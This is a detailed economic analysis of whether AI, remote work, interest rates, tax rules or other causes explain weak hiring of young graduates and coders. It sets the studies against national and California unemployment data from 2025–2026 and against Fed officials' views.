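The jobs people can do from home are largely the jobs AI can help with. *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) found a correlation of 0.77 between occupations' rankings for remote work and for AI exposure. Software developers are near the top of both rankings, and electricians and janitors are near the bottom.

Lambert and Schindler used 243 million records of new hires, taken from résumés, and 407 million job postings from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. When they tested exposure to AI and to remote work separately, they found that the junior share of new hires had fallen by about 5 percentage points more by 2025 in occupations two standard deviations more exposed to either one. For remote work, two standard deviations is roughly the difference in exposure between construction carpenters and financial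 analysts. When they included both in the same regression, the remote-work effect persisted, but the AI effect shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero.

When two predictors are this closely correlated, a regression can attribute the effect of the one measured less accurately to the other. Lambert and Schindler simulated this problem and concluded that the AI scores would have to be implausibly inaccurate to produce their result. They also found that firms that advertised remote or hybrid jobs in 2021 and 2022 hired a smaller share of junior workers in 2023–2025 than similar firms that did not.

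This is good evidence that remote work matters, but weaker evidence that AI does not. The comparison favors remote work because the main measure of remote work, the share of an occupation's postings that offer it, reflects what employers do. The main measure of AI exposure is an estimate of what a language model could help with, whether or not anyone uses one.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues got a different result when they applied the same remote-work measure to ADP's payroll records. Young workers' employment growth differed by 17.9 points between the most and least exposed occupations, and controlling for remote work reduced that gap only to 15.2 points. They then copied Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could, and AI exposure still predicted a fall in the junior share of new hires. They suspect the results differ because Lambert and Schindler rely on online profiles and the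 seniority of the position, while ADP's data show who is on the payroll and how old they are.

The ADP gap also appears among jobs that people rarely do from home, which remote work cannot easily explain. The AI-exposed jobs in that group include bank teller, office clerk and receptionist. But the economist David Deming notes in Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* that in Lambert and Schindler's data, junior hiring fell less in jobs like receptionist than in jobs like lawyer, where remote work is more common relative to AI exposure. The two studies may conflict partly because one measures how many young workers are employed and the other measures the junior share of hires. If an employer hires half as many receptionists of every age, the junior share of its hires stays the same, but it will soon have fewer young receptionists.

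Deming thinks remote work and AI acted in sequence, and doubts that they are competing explanations. In his account, remote work made juniors harder to train and moved office routines into shared documents, chat threads and customer-service tickets, where AI could later take them over. He cites research by Gregor Schubert showing that firms that adopted remote-work technology during the pandemic were more likely to invest in AI afterwards. If Deming is right, some of the damage that Lambert and Schindler attribute to remote work came through AI.

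Even so, Deming does not think AI can be the main cause, because the junior share of new hires was already about 5 percentage points below its 2019 level when ChatGPT came out. Remote work does not obviously explain why the ADP shortfall widened between July 2025 and June 2026. Americans still do about a quarter of their work from home, which is five times the 2019 share but far below the pandemic peak.

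### Low hiring across the economy

Low hiring affects people looking for their first job more than people who already have one. The Economic Policy Institute considers it a key cause of young graduates' recent trouble. The hires rate, which is new hires in a month as a share of employment, averaged 4.4 percent in the year to April 2022 and 3.3 percent in the year to March 2026. It was last that low in 2013 and 2014, when the labor market was still recovering from the Great Recession. With about 160 million jobs in total, employers would hire about 1.8 million more people a month at the 2022 rate.

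Fewer positions also came open because more workers stayed in their jobs. Over the same period, the share who left each month fell from 4.0 to 3.3 percent, largely because fewer people quit. Hiring remained weak in the spring of 2026, when the monthly rate fell from 3.5 percent in March to 3.2 percent in April, according to The Daily Upside's *Don’t Blame AI for College-Grad Unemployment*, even though job openings were at their highest in almost two years.

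The Economic Policy Institute found that the hires rate fell by 0.8 percentage points overall between 2023 and 2026, but by less in the industries where young graduates tend to work. It fell most in leisure and hospitality, where AI can do little of the work. If AI were behind the slowdown, hiring should have fallen most in the industries with the most office work.

The institute also looked at the information sector, which many analysts watch for early signs of AI's effects. The sector lost 8.5 percent of its jobs between 2023 and 2026, but it had grown so much before then that it was only 2.0 percent smaller in 2026 than in 2019. It employs 2.3 percent of young graduates. If they lost jobs there at the sector's overall rate, the losses would amount to 0.2 percent of all young graduates' jobs (0.085 × 0.023). A broader group of high-tech industries, which employs about a tenth of young graduates,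 shrank by only 0.7 percent.

Industry figures are an imprecise way to find an AI effect, however. The computer systems design firms that employ many coders are classified under professional and business services, not information. A hospital could stop hiring junior analysts because of AI while hiring more nurses. The survey that supplies the hires rate does not record workers' age or occupation, so the institute could not check for this.

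Its results also don't explain why unemployment rose by similar amounts among young graduates and other young people if hiring held up better in graduates' industries. Either many young people without degrees stopped looking for work, or something besides low hiring was hurting graduates. AI is one possible cause, since young graduates are more exposed to it. They average 1.00 on the exposure scale that the Economic Policy Institute used, where the average occupation scores zero, while young workers without degrees average −0.61.

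A general hiring slowdown can also produce the age pattern in the ADP data, even without AI. *Looking for the Ladder* (Iscenko and Curto Millet, 2026) describes a hypothetical occupation with equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65 that hires and dismisses nobody for a year. The 25-year-olds turn 26 and no new 22-year-olds arrive, so the group aged 22 to 25 shrinks by a quarter. Every older group gains as many people as it loses. If the intake of 22-year-olds instead drops by 20 percent and stays there, the youngest group is 5 percent smaller after one year and 20 percent smaller after four.

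This arithmetic explains why the youngest workers suffer most, but the ADP gap is between exposed and less exposed jobs at the same age. A uniform slowdown could still create such a gap, because exposed jobs more often require a degree. A warehouse's 22-year-olds may have been hired at 18, whereas an accounting firm has to recruit its 22-year-olds from outside. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this on workers aged 18 to 21 and on jobs that do not require a degree, where patterns of entry are more alike. They found a similar gap in both, although the numbers for the younger group are small and volatile. Low hiring, which itself needs explaining, probably accounts for much of young people's difficulty but not for the difference between exposed and other jobs.

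### Interest rates and the end of the tech boom

Iscenko and Curto Millet, both economists at Google, think the Fed caused the weak hiring by raising interest rates. When borrowing costs more, firms postpone projects that take years to pay off, and they stop hiring for them. The Fed started raising rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release. If interest rates were responsible, hiring for jobs exposed to AI should have turned down that spring, whereas a downturn caused by AI should have come in 2023 at the earliest.

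Iscenko and Curto Millet have a strong case on the timing of job postings. They analyzed 238 million US postings, using the "Canaries" study's definition of exposure. Vacancies in the most exposed fifth of occupations peaked in March and April 2022, then fell sharply for the rest of the year. Employment would be expected to fall a few months later, as people left and firms did not replace them. About 38 percent of workers in the most exposed occupations are in information, finance, or professional and technical services, which Iscenko and Curto Millet consider especially sensitive to the cost of capital. The share is less than 2 percent in the least exposed occupations. Google has an interest in the answer because it sells AI, but that does not affect the timing of the decline in postings.

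They also doubt that firms could have acted on AI so quickly. The first "Canaries" paper reported a fall in employment among young software engineers and customer service workers, and almost half of that fall had happened by June 2023. OpenAI had only started letting other companies build ChatGPT's model into their software that March, and it didn't launch a version of ChatGPT for businesses until August. At the end of 2023, fewer than 10 percent of large firms told the Census Bureau that they planned to use AI in producing goods or services within six months.

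Finally, Iscenko and Curto Millet found that postings for junior and senior roles in exposed occupations had fallen roughly in parallel, with junior postings stabilizing sooner. This conflicts with Lambert and Schindler, who found that the share of postings open to people with three years' experience or less had fallen by about 3 percentage points in the more exposed occupations. Iscenko and Curto Millet used a seniority label that the data company infers from job titles and descriptions. If employers kept the title "analyst" but began asking for four years' experience, the label might not change.

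The "Canaries" team replied on 9 February 2026, two weeks before Cook's speech, in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026). They reported that the occupations most exposed to AI are on average less sensitive to interest rates. Construction, for example, depends heavily on interest rates and has little exposure to AI. Both sides draw on work by Gregor Zens and colleagues. Iscenko and Curto Millet cite their finding that monetary policy affects workers with easily automated tasks most, while the "Canaries" team used their data on individual occupations. The two results need not conflict, because the tasks that older machines could automate were often in factories, while language models are better at office work.

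In the August 2026 revision, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that controlling for interest-rate sensitivity barely changed the gap in young workers' employment growth, which was 17.8 percentage points instead of 17.9. This does not settle whether interest rates explain the gap, because the measure of sensitivity has limitations. Zens and colleagues estimated it from rate changes before 2020, which mainly affected goods-producing industries, and they did not estimate it separately for young workers. Higher rates in 2022 also coincided with a collapse in technology investment, so earlier rate changes may not be comparable. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that the measure may not capture how the 2022 increases affected office jobs.

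In their February reply, Brynjolfsson and colleagues reported that when they compared jobs within the same firm, the decline for exposed young workers became significant only in 2024. They wrote that the earlier declines were probably due at least in part to "other factors, not just AI". By the time Cook spoke, the researchers whose study best supports an AI effect on young workers had therefore publicly stopped attributing all of the 2022 and 2023 decline to AI. An AI effect starting in 2024 is more plausible, but the evidence for that date comes from the within-firm estimates, which became much weaker in the August revision.

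That revision contains a better argument against interest rates and the end of the pandemic boom as explanations. Young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, then fell by about 30 points. The fall had reversed the earlier rise by November 2022. A return to normal should have stopped there, but the decline continued for more than three years, while interest rates leveled off and then came down.

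The argument is weaker for the technology boom. The mid-2020 peak came before the wave of tech hiring in 2021 and 2022, and probably reflects lockdowns, when waiters were more likely than office workers to lose their jobs. Better evidence on the tech boom is that the ADP gap extends well beyond technology firms and coders.

Sweden provides another check on the timing because its central bank began raising rates in April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT's release. The Swedish study described in ProMarket used this interval and every vacancy advertised on the public employment service's website, and found little sign of an AI effect overall. Interest rates and the end of the boom probably explain most of the early fall in postings for exposed jobs, but they don't explain well why the gap was still growing in 2026.

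### Taxes, offshoring and the supply of graduates

A change in US tax law made software developers more expensive from 2022. Until then, firms could deduct research costs, including software development, in the year they paid them. The 2017 tax act required firms to spread domestic costs over five years, with only 10 percent deductible in the first. A start-up that spent all of its $1 million in revenue on US developers would owe tax on a paper profit of $900,000 in the first year. Congress restored the immediate deduction for domestic research in July 2025.

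If the tax rule mattered, hiring should have weakened in 2022 and recovered from mid-2025, and only in jobs that involve research or software. Postings for software developers did rise in late 2025 and early 2026, though they had begun to recover before the law changed. The rule cannot explain the gap among young workers in jobs unrelated to software, but it could still have contributed to the slowdown in coder employment. Crane and Soto's industry control cannot rule this out, because the rule raised the cost of a firm's developers but not its accountants.

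Offshoring is harder to assess because none of these studies measures it directly. Once a team works remotely, an employer may decide that its next member can be in Poland or India. If offshoring explained the losses, they should be limited to jobs that people can do remotely. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite the gap among tellers, clerks and receptionists as evidence that offshoring is not the only cause. Their list also includes bookkeepers, whose work firms have long sent abroad, which weakens this evidence. Offshoring could account for some of the shortfall among coders, whose work is easy to move.

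A growing supply of graduates could raise their unemployment even if employers wanted as many of them as before. According to the Economic Policy Institute, more young graduates have been looking for work, and their employment has not kept pace. But when supply grows and demand stays the same, employment rises and pay falls, and the ADP data show neither for young people in exposed jobs. A larger supply may help explain the unemployment rate among recent graduates, and perhaps its slow rise since before the pandemic, but it does not explain why fewer young people work in exposed jobs.

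Graduates may also have become less well prepared because the pandemic disrupted their schooling. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that in occupations where more than 70 percent of workers have degrees, young workers' employment fell overall, with little difference between the occupations more and less exposed to AI. This suggests that something was hurting graduate jobs in general. In occupations where fewer than 30 percent have degrees, young workers' employment grew in the least exposed occupations and fell in the most exposed. A decline in the quality of college graduates cannot explain that pattern.

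Controlling for interest rates, remote work and education together cuts the gap in young workers' employment growth from 17.9 to 8.0 percentage points. The margin of error is about 11 points either way, so the remaining gap could be zero or as large as the original. The education control accounts for nearly all of the reduction, and it may remove part of AI's effect.

### How the explanations compare

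| Explanation | Timing | Age pattern | Occupation pattern | Coders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Fits the widening since 2024, but came too late for the 2019 reversal in graduate unemployment or the fall in postings from spring 2022 | Fits if AI does beginners' tasks | Fits, but the gap halves after adjusting for education | Fits the shortfall since mid-2024, but not the smaller shortfall where programming matters most |
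| Remote work | Fits the age gap that opened in the pandemic, but not the 2019 reversal or the widening in 2025–26 | Fits, since beginners lose most from distance | Fits most office jobs, but not tellers or clerks | Fits fewer juniors, but not slower growth in the total |
| Low hiring | Fits the weakness since 2022 | Fits, since newcomers depend on hiring | Leaves the gap between exposed and other jobs unexplained | Leaves the gap between coders and their colleagues unexplained |
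| Interest rates and the tech bust | Fits 2022 and 2023, but not the widening since | Fits, through reduced hiring | Fits technology and finance, but the gap extends beyond tech | Fits the industry-wide part of the slowdown |
| Research tax rule | Fits a slowdown from 2022 | Gives no reason why the young fared worse | Limited to research and software | Could explain part of the shortfall |
| Offshoring | No direct evidence | Fits if firms send basic tasks abroad | Fits remote-friendly jobs only | Could explain part of the shortfall |
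| Graduate supply | Could fit the slow deterioration since before 2019 | Fits higher unemployment, but not lower employment | Leaves the fall in exposed jobs unexplained | Does not fit slower growth |

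## Why economy-wide figures stayed calm

When Cook spoke, national unemployment was 4.3 percent. By November 2026 it was 4.0 percent, and new claims for unemployment benefits had fallen to their lowest level since 1969. Both of the problems she described could exist alongside these figures, because coders and recent graduates are too few to move the national rate much. If every missing coder job meant one more unemployed person, the rate would be about 0.3 percentage points higher, and the rise in unemployment among recent graduates adds less than 0.1 points. Studies disagree about whether unemployment has risen more in occupations exposed to AI. Studies that find a larger rise attribute it to people staying unemployed longer, which can happen without more layoffs.

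### From February to November 2026

The unemployment rate Cook quoted, 4.3 percent, was for January. The rate had been 4.5 percent in November 2025, according to Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026), which reproduces the BLS figures. The table below compares the labor market around the time of her speech with the latest readings.

| Measure | Around Cook's speech | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate | 4.3% (January) | 4.0% (November) |
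| Labor-force participation rate | 62.1% (January) | 61.8% (November) |
| Share of people aged 16 and over with a job | 59.4% (January) | 59.3% (November) |
| Job openings rate | 4.0% (December 2025) | 4.6% (October) |
| Hires rate | 3.3% (average, year to March) | 3.4% (October) |

Layoffs were still low in late 2026. Employers laid off or discharged 1 percent of their workers in October, close to a record low, according to Irwin's *White-collar opportunities drive job openings* (2026). Weekly claims for unemployment insurance, a more timely measure of layoffs, stayed at or below 230,000 from January through November, including in February, when Cook made her claim. In the week of Thanksgiving they fell to 181,000, the lowest since 1969, according to ABC News' *US unemployment claims tumble to 181,000, lowest since 1969* (2026). Holidays make the seasonal adjustment unreliable, but the four-week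 average was also low, at 194,000. It had mostly been between 200,000 and 240,000 since the start of 2022, according to a chart in Brown's *Jobless claims fall to multidecade low* (2026). Because the labor force is about twice as large as in 1969, claims per worker are about half what they were then.

Neither measure covers people looking for their first job, because they have no job to be laid off from and generally lack the earnings record needed to claim benefits.

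Unemployment fell only because fewer people were looking for work, and the share of people with jobs was slightly lower in November than in January. *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) reports that the labor force shrank by 1 million over the year to November. If participation had stayed at 62.1 percent, the labor force would have had about 800,000 more people. If all of them had been unemployed, the unemployment rate would have been 4.5 percent. That is an extreme case, since many people who leave the labor force are retiring.

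Economists disagreed about whether the November figures were good. Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics called them "awesomely strong", because most people who want work already have it. Heather Long of Navy Federal Credit Union called them "shockingly weak", because few industries were hiring. Both readings fit a labor market where people with jobs are comfortable but the unemployed struggle to find work.

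### How far coders and graduates could move the national rate

The 6.9 million people unemployed in November were 4.03 percent of the labor force, which therefore had about 171 million people in it. Crane and Soto's estimate of the coder jobs that might have existed without language models was about 500,000. If each one had left one more person unemployed, the effect on the national rate would be

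500,000 ÷ 171,000,000 ≈ 0.29 percentage points.

The effect on the national unemployment rate is small, at most 0.29 percentage points, because coders held only about 3.7 percent of jobs to begin with. The true effect is probably much smaller. Crane and Soto expect that many of the people who would have become coders found other work. Others would have come from abroad, and they don't appear in US unemployment figures if no American firm recruits them. If one in five of the missing coders were unemployed, the national rate would be 0.06 points higher. Even the full 0.29 points would have built up over three years at less than 0.01 points a month, which is hard to see in a headline rate that BLS reports to one decimal place.

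The effect of recent graduates is smaller still. They make up only a few percent of the labor force. If the share is 4 percent, there are about 7 million of them, and the 2.1-point rise in the New York Fed's rate between March 2019 and the end of 2025 adds

0.04 × 2.1 ≈ 0.08 percentage points

to the national rate. That is about 140,000 people, or one in fifty of the unemployed. Over the three years to early 2026, which is closer to Cook's "past few years", the graduates' rate rose by 1.6 points, according to SIEPR's *What is really happening to jobs?*. That adds 0.06 points. These figures include the whole rise in graduate unemployment, whatever caused it, so AI's part must be smaller unless something else was pulling graduate unemployment down.

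The two effects also overlap, because a 24-year-old graduate who would have become a software developer counts in both. Together they cannot reach 0.4 points.

AI may also be adding jobs elsewhere, which national figures would include. Manufacturing employment grew by 13,000 in November, helped by heavy investment in AI. SIEPR cites a study in which employment at firms that bought AI services grew by 10 percent in the two years after adoption, mostly at the firms that spent the most per employee. Firms that are already growing probably find it easier to pay for AI, so the study does not show that AI caused the growth. In Census Bureau data, only 5 percent of firms report that AI has affected their employment, and as many of them report gains as losses. The gains and losses may involve different numbers of jobs, but the data show little sign of a large net loss.

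### What a rate of 4 percent can rule out

A change of 0.3 points is hard to distinguish from sampling error in the CPS. The survey reaches at most 51,000 employed people a month, or about 53,000 in the labor force. With unemployment at 4.3 percent, the standard error for one month is then at least

√(0.043 × 0.957 ÷ 53,000) ≈ 0.0009, or 0.09 percentage points.

A comparison of the national unemployment rate in two months a few years apart has a margin of error of about 0.25 points. The largest possible coder effect barely exceeds that margin, and the graduate effect is only a third of it. Averaging over many months would reduce the error, but the bigger problem would remain: nobody knows what unemployment would have been without AI. The rate fell by half a point between November 2025 and November 2026 for reasons that had little to do with coders. To detect an AI effect of 0.3 points, an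 economist would have to know the combined effect of interest rates, tariffs, immigration policy and retirement to within a couple of tenths of a point.

The same difficulty makes Cook's claim hard to refute with national data. Unemployment fell by 0.3 percentage points between January and November 2026, which counts slightly against her, but a change of that size would be weak evidence in either direction. Cook reasonably said that it was too soon to see the effects in aggregate data, but this meant that the evidence for a transition had to come from narrower groups, where samples are smaller and other explanations are harder to rule out.

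National figures rule out a large effect so far. The lowest unemployment rate of recent years was 3.4 percent in early 2023, when employers were unusually short of workers. If the rate would have been at least that high without AI, AI has added at most about 0.6 points to the November 2026 rate, or 1 million people. This limit is rough, and it leaves out people who stopped looking for work. But an effect of 3 points would mean that unemployment without AI would be about 1 percent, which is not credible.

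One of the most alarming forecasts came from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said in May 2025 that AI could raise unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within one to five years (Lichtenberg, *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*, 2026). At 10 percent, about 17 million people would be unemployed, 10 million more than in November 2026. The forecast runs until 2030, so it has not yet failed, but after eighteen months the national figures showed no sign of such a rise.

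### Unemployment by AI exposure

Any effect of AI would be easier to detect in groups of occupations narrower than the whole economy but still large enough to survey reliably. SIEPR divided workers into fifths by the AI exposure of their occupations and calculated each group's unemployment rate from the CPS. Since 2022, the rate had risen by 0.77 percentage points in the most exposed fifth and by 0.85 points in the least exposed. SIEPR interpreted this as a broad softening of the labor market, without job losses driven by AI.

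That reading is fair, but the comparison is not very sensitive. The monthly survey includes only about 10,000 people in each fifth, so the 0.08-point gap between the two rises has a margin of error of roughly half a point. Unemployment in exposed occupations could have risen by an extra 0.4 points, or about 140,000 people in a fifth of the workforce, and still be consistent with these figures.

The comparison also assumes that without AI, unemployment would have risen by the same number of points in both groups. Most exposed jobs are office jobs, where unemployment is usually lower and rises less in a slowdown. For example, if the rate went from 2.0 to 2.77 percent in the most exposed occupations and from 5.0 to 5.85 percent in the least exposed, the rises would be similar in points, but unemployment would have grown by 39 percent in the first group and 17 percent in the second. If unemployment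 normally rises by fewer points among office workers in a downturn, and this time it rose by as many as in other jobs, something was hurting office workers in particular. That could have been AI, but remote work or the technology slump could have had the same effect.

In July 2026, Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, reached a conclusion similar to SIEPR's using a different way of ranking occupations. According to Lichtenberg, he compared workers in jobs where people use Claude to automate a large share of the tasks with workers in less exposed jobs, and found that unemployment had not worsened for the more exposed group relative to the other. He wrote that he did not see a significant impact of AI on the US labor market. He also noted that job openings roughly matched the number of unemployed people and that employment among people of prime working age was close to its highest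 in decades. "I don't expect unemployment to be noticeably higher a year from now," he added, at least not because of AI.

Anthropic sells AI, and reassuring people about jobs may help its sales. But McCrory publicly contradicted his own chief executive, so he is less likely to have been repeating a company line. His measure has the advantage of recording what people actually do with AI, at least with Claude. But his test, like SIEPR's, leaves out graduates who have never worked.

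McCrory attributes the calm to AI's uneven abilities. Claude does not handle all the tasks of any occupation in the Labor Department's O*NET database, and complex work still needs people to direct the systems and catch their mistakes. This explains why whole occupations have not vanished, but it is a less convincing reason for employment to be unaffected. If a firm's ten analysts each save a fifth of their time, the firm might manage with eight, unless it wants more analysis once each piece costs less.

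### Why the Cleveland Fed found something different

In November 2026, Barış Kaymak of the Cleveland Fed published the opposite result in *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*. He found that unemployment had risen more since late 2022 in occupations whose tasks are more exposed to AI's capabilities, especially among young workers. Unemployed workers from these occupations were taking longer to find new jobs, but employed workers were not losing or leaving their jobs any faster than before, relative to those in other occupations.

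The studies may disagree partly because they measure exposure differently. SIEPR used a score published in 2021, before the release of ChatGPT, and compared only the top and bottom fifths of workers. McCrory counted the tasks that people automate with Claude. Kaymak's ranking reflects what AI can do, whether or not anyone uses it for that. Crane and Soto found that such measures overlap only partly, so two studies of "exposed" workers can cover rather different people.

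The two studies also cover different periods. SIEPR measured the change since 2022, when vacancies for exposed jobs peaked in the spring and then fell sharply, while Kaymak started from late 2022. The gap between the two groups is only 0.08 points, so starting a few months earlier or later could reverse its sign. Kaymak also published later, and one more weak half-year for exposed workers would affect his result but not SIEPR's.

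The studies also measure different things. SIEPR compared unemployment rates among workers of all ages in each group. People aged 20 to 24 are about 9 percent of the labor force. If unemployment rose by an extra 2 points among young workers in exposed occupations but not among their older colleagues, the rate for the whole group would rise by only about an extra 0.18 points (0.09 × 2), well within SIEPR's margin of error. This cannot be the full explanation, because Kaymak found a larger rise in exposed occupations overall, not only among the young. But the unemployment rate combines the effects of job loss and job search. Kaymak separated the two, so he could detect a change in one that the other might have obscured.

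Kaymak's result seems the more informative of the two, because ADP's payroll records and the Dallas Fed's study of young workers also pointed to weak hiring rather than departures. In the Dallas study, new entrants' chance of finding work in the first month had held steady only for jobs with low AI exposure, which the Dallas Fed noted was not the usual business-cycle pattern. None of this shows that AI caused the longer searches, which a slump in technology and other office work could also explain.

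### How entry gets harder while layoffs stay low

When people take longer to find jobs, unemployment rises even if layoffs and new benefit claims don't. If the average job search in a group of exposed occupations lengthens from 3 months to 3.75, the number of people unemployed in those occupations at any time rises by a quarter.

That figure understates the difficulty for people trying to enter these occupations. They compete for the same vacancies with this larger group, most of whom have experience. An employer with a junior opening can choose someone who has already done the job, leaving the beginner to wait longer or look elsewhere. People with jobs notice little of this unless they want to change employers, and only 2.1 percent of workers quit in October.

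The Richmond Fed's *Worker Types, AI Exposure and the Recent Decline in Job-Finding Rates* (Borovičková and Macaluso, 2026) found the same mechanism in the economy as a whole, attributing almost all of the recent rise in unemployment to a fall in the rate at which people leave unemployment. The Minneapolis Fed's *Are Americans still looking?* (2026) reports that a growing share of job seekers have been unemployed for six months or longer. People with four years of college are still underrepresented among the long-term unemployed, but the gap is shrinking.

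### How much of the slowdown is in exposed jobs

A companion article, Borovičková and Macaluso's *Aggregate or Structural?* (2026), comes closest to measuring how much AI could have contributed to national unemployment. It first sorts people into three groups by their attachment to work. "Primary" workers, about 55 percent of the population, are almost always employed. "Secondary" workers, about 14 percent, are also attached to the labor force but become unemployed more often. The remaining 31 percent are often outside the labor force.

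In past business cycles, primary and secondary workers' exits from unemployment slowed and recovered together. Since 2023, exits have slowed more among primary workers, who normally have the least trouble finding a job. Borovičková and Macaluso split both groups at the median of an AI exposure score from 2020. The unusual slowdown was concentrated among primary workers in the more exposed occupations, while exits among less exposed primary workers moved more closely with those of secondary workers. Borovičková and Macaluso conclude that AI is the main source of this divergence.

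To see what this meant nationally, they wrote the overall exit rate as a weighted average:

exit rate = sum over groups of (group's share of the unemployed × group's exit rate)

Between July 2023 and March 2026, exits slowed most among primary workers in exposed occupations. But these workers were such a small share of the unemployed that they accounted for at most about a third of the national decline. Primary and secondary workers in less exposed occupations accounted for roughly half. Changes in the mix of groups explained less than 3 percent.

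National unemployment rose by about 0.9 points between early 2023 and early 2026. If slower exits caused nearly all of that rise, the third that came from exposed primary workers is about 0.3 points. That is too high as an estimate of AI's effect, because it includes the part of the slowdown that these workers shared with everyone else. If, for example, their monthly exit rate fell by 8 points while that of less exposed primary workers fell by 5, only 3 of the 8 points would be specific to exposed occupations, and the effect on national unemployment would be about 0.1 points. That is close to what Atkinson and Yamco describe as a slight effect so far.

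Even the smaller figure may reflect causes other than AI. Borovičková and Macaluso found only one earlier period, the early 2000s, when exits from unemployment slowed more for exposed primary workers than for others, and they link it to the spread of personal computers. But the dot-com bust also left many technology and office workers unemployed then, and the technology sector slumped again in 2022 and 2023. The precedent therefore supports blaming a tech bust for slower job-finding in these occupations about as well as it supports blaming a new technology. Borovičková and Macaluso's exit rate also counts people who stop looking for work, so a fall in it may partly mean that fewer unemployed people are giving up.

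Slower hiring of less exposed workers accounts for more of the rise in national unemployment than anything specific to exposed jobs, and AI is unlikely to have caused that slowdown. Hiring for exposed work may even have begun to improve. Irwin reported that in October 2026 job openings rose by 162,000 in finance and insurance and by 108,000 in professional and business services, although the overall hires rate did not change. One month of openings is weak evidence, but it fits the recovery in software postings earlier in the year.

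### California's unemployment claims

California has the most detailed public data on whether workers in exposed occupations are losing their jobs. In June 2026 the state launched a tracker that links unemployment insurance claims to the AI exposure of each claimant's former occupation. It uses two measures of exposure, one based on what AI could do and the other on how often people currently use it for the work. Because claims are administrative records, researchers can break them down by region, industry and education without the small samples that limit the CPS.

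The California Policy Lab's *California Launches First-in-the-Nation Tool Linking AI Exposure to Unemployment Insurance Trends* (2026) reports no statewide surge in unemployment insurance claims from occupations highly exposed to AI up to May 2026. In the San Francisco Bay Area, however, claims from these occupations rose sharply after the release of ChatGPT and stayed above their earlier level. Claims also rose statewide among college-educated workers in exposed occupations, and much less among similarly educated workers in jobs with low exposure. Among people with a master's degree or doctorate in highly exposed occupations, claims rose from about 13,000 in November 2022 to between 16,000 and 22,000 a month since mid-2023.

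These exceptions are partly consistent with AI as a cause, since the Bay Area adopted AI early and the comparison by exposure holds education roughly constant. The timing fits less well, because claims from highly educated workers had already reached their new range by mid-2023, when few firms used AI, and did not keep climbing as the tools improved. Claims in the information sector had returned to their earlier level by late 2025, as expected after a temporary tech slump. Claims in professional services remained elevated, which such a slump explains less easily. The California Policy Lab warns that the tracker cannot show whether AI caused any particular layoff.

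The state's announcement, *California becomes the first state to launch a tool* (California Governor's Office, 2026), went further, with a heading that said the data showed "no evidence of rising unemployment from AI". The tracker counts claims, so it would miss a rise in unemployment caused by longer job searches or fewer openings for beginners. The announcement also reports that the number of exposed claimants had not risen disproportionately in any age group. That is consistent with employers keeping their junior staff while hiring fewer new ones, but also with AI having no effect on young workers.

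California's figures also show how a local problem can easily go unnoticed in a national total. The increase among workers with advanced degrees is 3,000 to 9,000 claims a month. Americans file about 870,000 new claims a month when the weekly figure is 200,000, so the increase is 0.3 to 1 percent of the national total. National claims often change by more than that from one week to the next.

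## How Fed officials read the evidence

In February 2026, three Fed governors described AI's effect on jobs within eight days of each other. Michael Barr thought AI might be starting to hurt young workers in some sectors, Cook said a transition had begun, and Christopher Waller said a widely read report overstated the danger. These differences mattered little for interest rates in 2026, because inflation was the bigger problem. By September, Cook saw only limited evidence of widespread disruption to jobs. She had joined a unanimous vote to raise rates, and she said building AI data centers was one cause of high inflation.

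### Barr, Cook and Waller in February

Barr (2026) gave the speech *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?* to the New York Association for Business Economics on 17 February. He cited the ADP payroll study and Hosseini and Lichtinger's résumé study as evidence that AI "may be starting to adversely affect some groups", by which he meant mainly people beginning their careers in some sectors. Unlike Cook a week later, he gave his sources. He also relied on the number of young people working in jobs exposed to AI, whereas Cook relied on unemployment among all recent graduates, which is harder to link to AI.

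Barr found the research more reassuring about people who already had jobs. In a paper by Menaka Hampole and colleagues, AI replaced labor in particular tasks, but total employment changed little because workers moved to other tasks and firms expanded elsewhere. In a New York Fed survey from September 2025, some firms using AI reported reduced hiring plans and limited layoffs, but far more planned to retrain their staff. But retraining doesn't help someone looking for a first job, and a firm that finds new work for its existing staff has fewer vacancies to fill.

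Barr compared this evidence with three scenarios. Under gradual adoption, productivity grows at least as fast as in the late 1990s, and many displaced workers retrain or find other jobs. In a "jobless boom", AI agents replace many professional and service workers, and layoffs soar. If AI stalls, the main danger is to the financial system rather than to jobs, because investors have paid for capacity that nobody needs. Barr judged the research most consistent with gradual adoption but accepted that the more extreme scenarios remained possible. Low layoffs count against a jobless boom, but a shortage of openings for beginners could be an early stage of either gradual adoption or a jobless boom.

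Barr and Cook disagreed less than their language suggests. Gradual adoption is also a transition, and Barr too warned of "serious short-term disruptions." But he thought AI had so far behaved like earlier technologies such as the personal computer, while Cook spoke of the biggest reorganization of work in generations.

According to Curran, Cook said in the panel discussion that AI might take five to ten years to show up in economy-wide productivity statistics. Her argument about interest rates depends on whether AI is raising output while it displaces workers. If she is right about the delay, the Fed may have to set rates for years before those statistics show whether this is happening.

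Waller spoke at a separate event the same day as Cook. The day before, a little-known firm called Citrini Research had unsettled the stock market with a report on AI's risks to various parts of the world economy. Waller thought it exaggerated the threat to jobs, according to Curran, and he called AI "a tool" that would not replace people, though that description leaves open how many people employers will need. He was responding to a forecast, while Cook was describing recent data on two groups, so both could be right.

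### When unemployment is not slack

The Fed fights unemployment by making borrowing cheaper, so that households and firms spend more and employers hire to meet the demand. In her February speech, Cook argued that this might not work on unemployment caused by AI. If AI keeps raising productivity, the economy could grow strongly while some people lose their jobs. Their unemployment might not be a sign of weak demand, in which case lower interest rates might not reduce it without also adding to inflation. She thought education and workforce policy might suit the problem better.

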